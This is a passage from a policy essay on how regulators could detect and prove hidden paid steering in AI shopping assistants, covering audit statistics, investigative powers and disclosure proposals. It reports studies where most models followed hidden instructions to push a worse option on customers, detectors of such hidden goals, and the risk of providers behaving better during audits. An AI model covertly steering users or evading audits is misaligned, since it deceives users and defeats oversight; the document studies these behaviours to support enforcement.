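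**Confirmation before purchase.** Article 26 of the proposed DFA would require a shopping agent to disclose a commission and wait for the user's approval before buying. None of these experiments tested such a rule. The nearest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues, who offered people a second choice after a full explanation, which led only about 5% to give up their book. A confirmation screen might work better if it also showed a comparable product from a seller that pays no commission, giving the user an alternative. Researchers should test this before Parliament and the Council settle the wording.

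**A ban on mixing payment with answers** would target the model's promotion of sponsored products. In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the model promoted it, compared with 26.8% when the model only listed it first. Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the coin-jar experiment, argued for eliminating human advisers' conflicts of interest instead of just disclosing them, according to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. Salvi and colleagues likewise suggest that lawmakers could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims.

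Such a ban would cost providers less than it might seem, because they could still sell ads in a separate box, as OpenAI does. The best argument against the ban is that a paid recommendation can be a good one. People in the experiment who were talked into a book valued it about as much as other people valued theirs. That supports letting a seller advertise a good mattress, but not letting the seller pay to influence how the assistant describes other mattresses.

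A ban would also be hard to enforce through complaints. When the model hid its intentions, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, so an agency would have to look for breaches itself.

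## Can an agency detect and prove hidden influence at scale?

An agency looking for hidden influence in AI answers has to produce much of the evidence itself, because each answer appears on one person's screen and the next person to ask the same question will probably get a different one. Older forms of hidden influence leave a more lasting record. A paid article stays in print, and a fake review stays on a website until somebody deletes it, so investigators can save it, date it and trace the account that posted it.

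Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a test in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. They almost never got the same list of brands twice. A shopper who complains that an assistant pushed one mattress may be unable to reproduce the recommendation.

Even if an assistant never gives the same list of brands twice, it could still name a particular brand in about a fifth of its answers every week. An auditor can estimate that rate and check whether it rises when money might be involved.

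### The audit an outsider can run

Suppose a mattress maker starts advertising in ChatGPT, and an agency wants to know whether ChatGPT now recommends that maker's mattress more often. The agency needs two groups of answers that differ only in the advertising. It could compare free accounts, which show ads, with Plus accounts, which don't, though the two may run different models. If ChatGPT favoured the maker equally on both, this comparison would not reveal it, and the agency would need answers from before the advertising began.

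The audit then has four steps:

1. List the competing brands before asking anything. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, recommend this because brands that the assistant never names would otherwise drop out of the audit.
2. Write many questions in the words shoppers use.
3. Put each question to both groups several times, in new sessions and at about the same time.
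4. Count how many answers name each brand, and note its position.

Position matters because a provider could move a partner from third place to first without changing how often the assistant names it. Malthouse and colleagues give a brand 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then average the points over all answers, so this move would triple the partner's score.

Suppose ChatGPT named the brand in 20% of answers before, and the agency wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise of this size. The number of answers it needs in each group is roughly:

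(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by luck. The last figure is the square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many answers.

| What the auditor wants to detect | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 20% to 25% for one brand | 1,090 |
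| The same rise for any of 40 brands | 2,300 |
| The same rise for any of 1,176 brands | 3,400 |
| A rise from 20% to 21% for one brand | 25,600 |
| A rise from 20% to 25% for one brand, but only among an unknown tenth of users | 101,000 |

An auditor who tested 40 brands at the 5% level would expect two false alarms if nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% by the number of brands solves this problem but requires slightly more answers.

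Personalised influence takes much more testing to detect. If a provider steers one user in ten, the average rate rises by only half a percentage point. The auditor can avoid most of the extra testing by guessing which users to imitate. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, for instance, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off. But a test account cannot reproduce years of a real user's stored conversations.

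The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question tend to be similar. Asking one question 1,090 times would show only how the assistant answers that question. If an agency asked 109 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the requirement could rise to about 2,070 answers per group. Using the same questions in both groups offsets part of this increase.

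How many times to repeat each question depends on what is being compared. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) found that one or two runs were enough to tell 250 different questions apart reliably, but for five versions of a single question about gifts, even five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. He therefore recommends a small pilot before the main audit.

His paper also shows the risks of using audits as evidence. The first version recommended fixed numbers of runs based on results that turned out to come from synthetic data, and the second version withdraws them. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. An agency that took such an audit to court would need to publish its questions, code and raw answers so that the provider's experts could check them. A written description may not be enough, since Maier and colleagues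 found it hard to reproduce a published steering rate from the paper alone.

Model updates can ruin a comparison between two dates. If OpenAI changes its model between May and July, the brand's rate may rise for reasons unrelated to advertising. Żatuchin points out that providers can also change the software around the model without announcing a new version. An auditor can partly guard against this by also tracking brands that do not advertise, because a general update should affect some of them too.

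### What real audits have found

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions from real chatbot conversations for their paper *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. In September 2026 they asked each question three times on ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, and the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that software developers use, and collected 1,536 answers.

Two ChatGPT answers to the same question had 18% of their products in common, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews.

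The developer versions were poor substitutes for the public ones. When the researchers sent the same question to both within a second of each other, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their cited websites, and the two versions of Gemini shared 15%. Developer access is cheaper and easier to automate, but an agency that relied on it would be testing a product that shoppers do not use.

An assistant's citations reveal little about why it chose a product. ChatGPT's developer version found about 37 pages per question and cited about three. An investigator who read only the cited pages could miss a planted article that changed the answer.

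The audit also found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. The FTC could use this finding in a case about hidden payments, since people are more likely to take "my pick" as independent advice than to take a plain list that way.

A larger audit, *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), looked for favouritism between brands in 19,200 answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy. Among 1,176 brands, the most popular fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions as the average brand. Letting the models search the web did not reduce the advantage.

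Monaco and colleagues then ran an experiment in which four models ranked five product pages. When only the brand and product names on one page were replaced with invented ones, the page ranked 0.44 places lower on average. Rewriting the text without changing any facts moved it by only 0.02 places. So a new mattress company may start at a disadvantage that nobody paid for and that honest GEO cannot easily remove.

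The studies by Malthouse and colleagues and by Monaco and colleagues both suggest that models favour brands that people look up and talk about. Malthouse and colleagues tested six models and found that a brand's prominence was associated with search interest and online discussion. The most prominent brands were often not the most popular by conventional measures, but this need not conflict with the findings of Monaco and colleagues, who measured popularity by Google searches.

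None of these audits found evidence that a seller had paid for a better recommendation, but they were not designed to find it and could hardly have done so from the answers alone.

### Why a biased answer does not prove a payment

Suppose the agency finds that the mattress brand's rate really did rise from 20% to 25% after its maker began advertising. There are several possible reasons:

- The campaign made people search for the brand and write about it.
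- A respected magazine tested the mattress and put it first.
- The provider updated its model or its search software.
- A GEO firm planted articles.
- The provider favoured an advertiser.

Only the last of these is hidden steering, but the agency would see the same five-point rise in every case. Deals with publishers can have a similar effect. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI has an agreement with the publisher Axel Springer, whose material may then appear more often in answers. If an Axel Springer publication likes the mattress, its maker benefits from the agreement without being a party to it.

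Further tests can make some explanations less likely. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. A campaign that doubled searches would therefore explain a rise of only about 0.3 answers per hundred. This estimate is rough because the figure comes from comparing different brands rather than following one brand over time.

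An auditor can also test the developer version with web search turned off. If the preference persists, recently planted articles are probably not the cause. But the provider could have trained the preference into the model, or the model could have learned it from years of honest praise in the training data.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise a hidden instruction from the conversation alone. The researchers gave 15 models everyday decisions with two options, such as whether an airline customer should take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. They recorded which option each model preferred without a commercial goal, then told it to promote the other one. In the airline example, one model had recommended the refund in all 20 trials, but after the instruction it urged a customer who was short of money to take the voucher.

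Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. The researchers trained detectors to distinguish sales pushes caused by an instruction from those that models made without one. Given one of each, a detector ranked the pair correctly about 94% of the time when the operator had not told the assistant to hide its goal. When the operator had, this fell to 61% for the models in the training data and 53% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Two people who judged 50 replies with hidden goals were right 56% and 66% of the time.

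Training the detector on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the figure from 53% to 84%. The detector could help an agency decide which conversations to examine, but it is much too weak to prove who gave an order.

The researchers knew the truth because they had written the instructions. An agency could know it too if it obtained a provider's system prompt and access to the model. It could then run the assistant with and without a suspicious sentence in the prompt and measure the difference. If the steering came from training, the agency would need records of what the provider rewarded, earlier versions of the model, or an employee willing to explain the training.

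### Which powers reach the records

The FTC's civil investigative demands can reach all of these except perhaps the willing employee, and the FTC can still compel an employee's testimony. State attorneys general can issue similar demands (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining civil investigative demand*). The FTC can use a statistical audit to decide which documents to request, but it doesn't need one first, since courts will generally enforce a demand that is reasonably relevant to a lawful investigation and not too burdensome.

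On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began after safety incidents involving AI models. Nothing reported so far suggests that it covers paid recommendations.

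Two earlier FTC requests came closer. In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI for its advertising claims and for any research on how consumers understood its products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how their chatbots generated answers and how they made money from users' engagement. Its main concern was children who used chatbots as companions. The FTC could investigate commercial steering by asking the same questions, and also asking how the companies make money from sellers.

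The FTC has also used these demands in the advertising industry. Rijo reports that the agency sent them to 17 firms while investigating "brand safety", the practice of keeping ads away from certain content, before it sued the advertising groups WPP, Publicis and Dentsu.

In the EU, national consumer authorities can demand relevant documents and data from a trader and trace payments. For the largest services, the DSA also lets the European Commission order access to databases and algorithms and ask the company to explain them. The Commission can use these powers only when investigating a breach of the DSA, whereas hidden advertising mainly breaches consumer law. ChatGPT's extra DSA duties start in January 2027, so they have not yet been tested on its shopping advice.

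Researchers may detect hidden influence before an agency does. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers. Researchers could make a similar request for data on how often ChatGPT recommended brands to shoppers before and after those brands became advertisers. The DSA also gives non-profit researchers a right to publicly accessible data on a service, though private conversations hardly qualify.

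Chinese rules require providers whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion to file details with the CAC, including the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment. Officials can also inspect the service and require technical help. They can compare the filing with the assistant's behaviour, but a general description is unlikely to mention a preference for partner brands. There seems to be no public case in which the CAC used a filing to uncover such a preference.

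### Where an investigator can get a grip

Paid placement is the easiest kind of hidden influence to trace. The advertiser has an account, the provider sends invoices, and both keep records of what the money bought. From January, European authorities will also be able to look up ChatGPT's ads in a public archive. A deal is harder to find if the companies hide it in a broad partnership contract, but an agency can still demand the contract.

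An investigator looking into hidden steering knows which company to question but may not know what to look for. All the evidence is inside the company, and it may not include a written instruction such as "prefer our partners", because the model could have learned the preference from training that rewarded revenue.

Many smaller businesses also run chatbots on their own websites. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites with third-party chatbot plug-ins. A furniture shop could tell its chatbot to push the mattress with the highest profit margin, and the company that built the underlying model might never know. Each shop is easy to identify, but an agency cannot send a 50-page demand to all of them.

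Anyone can save planted articles, but the GEO firm that placed them may close, move abroad or change its name. The seller is usually a better target because it has a product, a shop and a bank account. But fake praise does not prove that the seller ordered it. Lisi, the firm that CCTV exposed, offered to plant damaging claims about competitors, and a rival could just as easily plant clumsy praise to get a mattress maker into trouble. To prove who ordered the praise, investigators need bank records or a contract showing who paid the GEO firm.

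When an agent earns a commission, each purchase leaves a record of the order, price, seller and fee. An agency could take 10,000 mattress orders and check whether the agent chose high-commission sellers more often than their prices and ratings would predict. Intermediaries make this harder. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the operators of shopping and search tools placed the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers that returned ads. The researchers could link only ten servers to an advertising network through the servers' own descriptions. Regulators therefore cannot reach most of this advertising by supervising a few large ad companies.

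The ads also changed when the researchers rephrased a plain topic as a request to buy it online. An investigator who asks only general questions may see different ads than a buyer would, or none.

### A few officials and a great many answers

About 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 concerned products or services, according to research that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite. ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week in July of that year, so if the same share applied to messages, about 360 million a week would have concerned products or services. The FTC had roughly 1,200 employees in 2025, and they also dealt with mergers and competition.

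The work an audit requires grows with the number of assistants, product categories and countries, but it does not have to grow with the number of users. A sample of 1,090 answers per group is about as informative for an assistant that gives a billion answers as for one that gives a million. To test one brand in each of 50 categories on five assistants, an agency would need 545,000 answers. If each answer took a minute to collect, 50 computers running continuously could finish in about eight days.

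Collecting answers is therefore affordable, but investigating the resulting leads is not. At the 5% significance level, those 250 comparisons would produce about 12 false alarms. If there were also eight real cases and the audit caught six, investigators would have about 18 leads, two-thirds of them false. Each lead could mean months of arguing with a provider's lawyers over documents. The FTC has brought only a few public cases under its Consumer Review Rule in two years. A second round of testing with new questions would cheaply remove most of the false leads.

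Agencies can do far more about planted content by tracing the firm and its customers than by judging each article. The cheapest Chinese GEO firms published at least 300 articles a day for a client. At that rate, a firm with 27 clients, as many as Baifu had, would publish 8,100 a day. An official who checked one article every ten minutes would get through 48 in a working day, so checking that firm's output would take about 170 officials. Officials in Beijing built their case against Baifu from one inspection of its office, contracts and website.

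### Should providers have to explain themselves?

Several proposals would move some of this work from the agency to the company. The simplest is to require companies to keep records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting assistants require businesses to register their commercial goals, so that an investigator could look up a goal instead of inferring it. The AI Advertising Disclosure Act would require something similar for payment deals. Saving a dated copy of each version of a system prompt costs almost nothing, but keeping old models and complete training data costs much more.

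A dishonest company could leave a secret goal out of its register, but the agency could then bring a second, much simpler charge. It would only need to find one unregistered instruction. Registration would also make it harder for managers to say that nobody had decided to favour the partner.

Reversing the burden of proof goes further. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that companies can hide unfair practices in the design of their services, where outsiders cannot find them. They quote an earlier proposal that the trader should have to give "a meaningful explanation" and disclose relevant evidence once there is some indication of an unfair practice. An unexplained five-point rise for an advertiser would seem to be such an indication.

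Shifting the burden of proof to providers could expose innocent ones to constant accusations, because popular brands get more recommendations anyway and some increases happen by chance. Providers also can't always explain their own models. An agency should therefore have to repeat its audit and include comparison brands before the burden shifts. The provider should then have to investigate, since only it can run the model with and without an instruction, compare old versions and disclose the contracts. It should lose the case only if it refuses to do so or the results point to steering.

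Independent audits would check providers before anyone complained. The DSA already requires audits of the largest services, along with risk assessments by the companies themselves. Albert, Sax and Helberger find that in the first three rounds of those assessments, companies tended to blame "bad actors" and rarely examined their own designs. Companies also choose and pay their auditors. A law could limit this problem by specifying what auditors must test, such as whether a provider recommends advertisers at a different rate from similar brands.

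A provider might also recognise an audit and behave better during it, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesel cars to emit less during emissions tests. Hundreds of identical questions from new accounts are easy to spot. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues made their visits look like those of ordinary Dutch households by using home internet connections and a new browser profile each time. An official auditor could do the same and then compare its results with a sample of the provider's own logs. The logs contain people's private conversations, so the provider should first remove names and everything unrelated to shopping.

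If there were a duty of loyalty to users, the agency would not have to find a payment, but it would still have to prove that the advice was worse for users. This is easiest to prove when the products are identical and only the price differs, as when two shops sell the same mattress.

Another approach would make providers liable for what their assistants repeat from web pages. This would give providers a strong reason to filter planted content, and would spare agencies from pursuing GEO firms around the world. But the safest response for providers would be to recommend only famous brands, and the findings of Monaco and colleagues suggest that unknown brands already struggle. Providers also can't check every page on the web. Liability that began only after someone reported a false page would avoid most of these problems, though the page would still mislead people until then.

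For shopping agents, companies could build disclosure into the technical standards that agents use, which Busch calls "compliance by protocol". Pouryousef and colleagues propose a version in which every paid item that a tool returns would carry fields for the advertiser, the reason for showing it, the commercial relationship and the true destination of the link. The shopping app would display these fields itself, so the model could not drop them. Operators could lie in the fields, but software could check their declarations against the affiliate codes in the links. Operators could also rearrange their tools to avoid a label, and a ban on evading the rules might help against that. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists such a ban among the DFA's provisions.

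Agencies could also use AI to monitor other AI systems. Jiang and colleagues found that trained detectors could tell with 83% accuracy whether a sales push exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as money trouble. General-purpose models that were only prompted with the question reached at most 62%, so an agency could not just ask a chatbot. The detectors also missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because sympathetic and manipulative sentences use similar words.

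False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. Suppose one shopping answer in 1,000 contains hidden steering, and an agency has a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That is roughly as accurate as the best detectors Jiang and colleagues trained on examples of hidden goals, and far more accurate than those trained only on examples of open goals. In a million answers, the detector would flag 800 that contain steering and about 50,000 that don't. No agency could accuse a company based on one flag, but it could compare the number of flags per provider and send its next demand for documents to the provider with the most.
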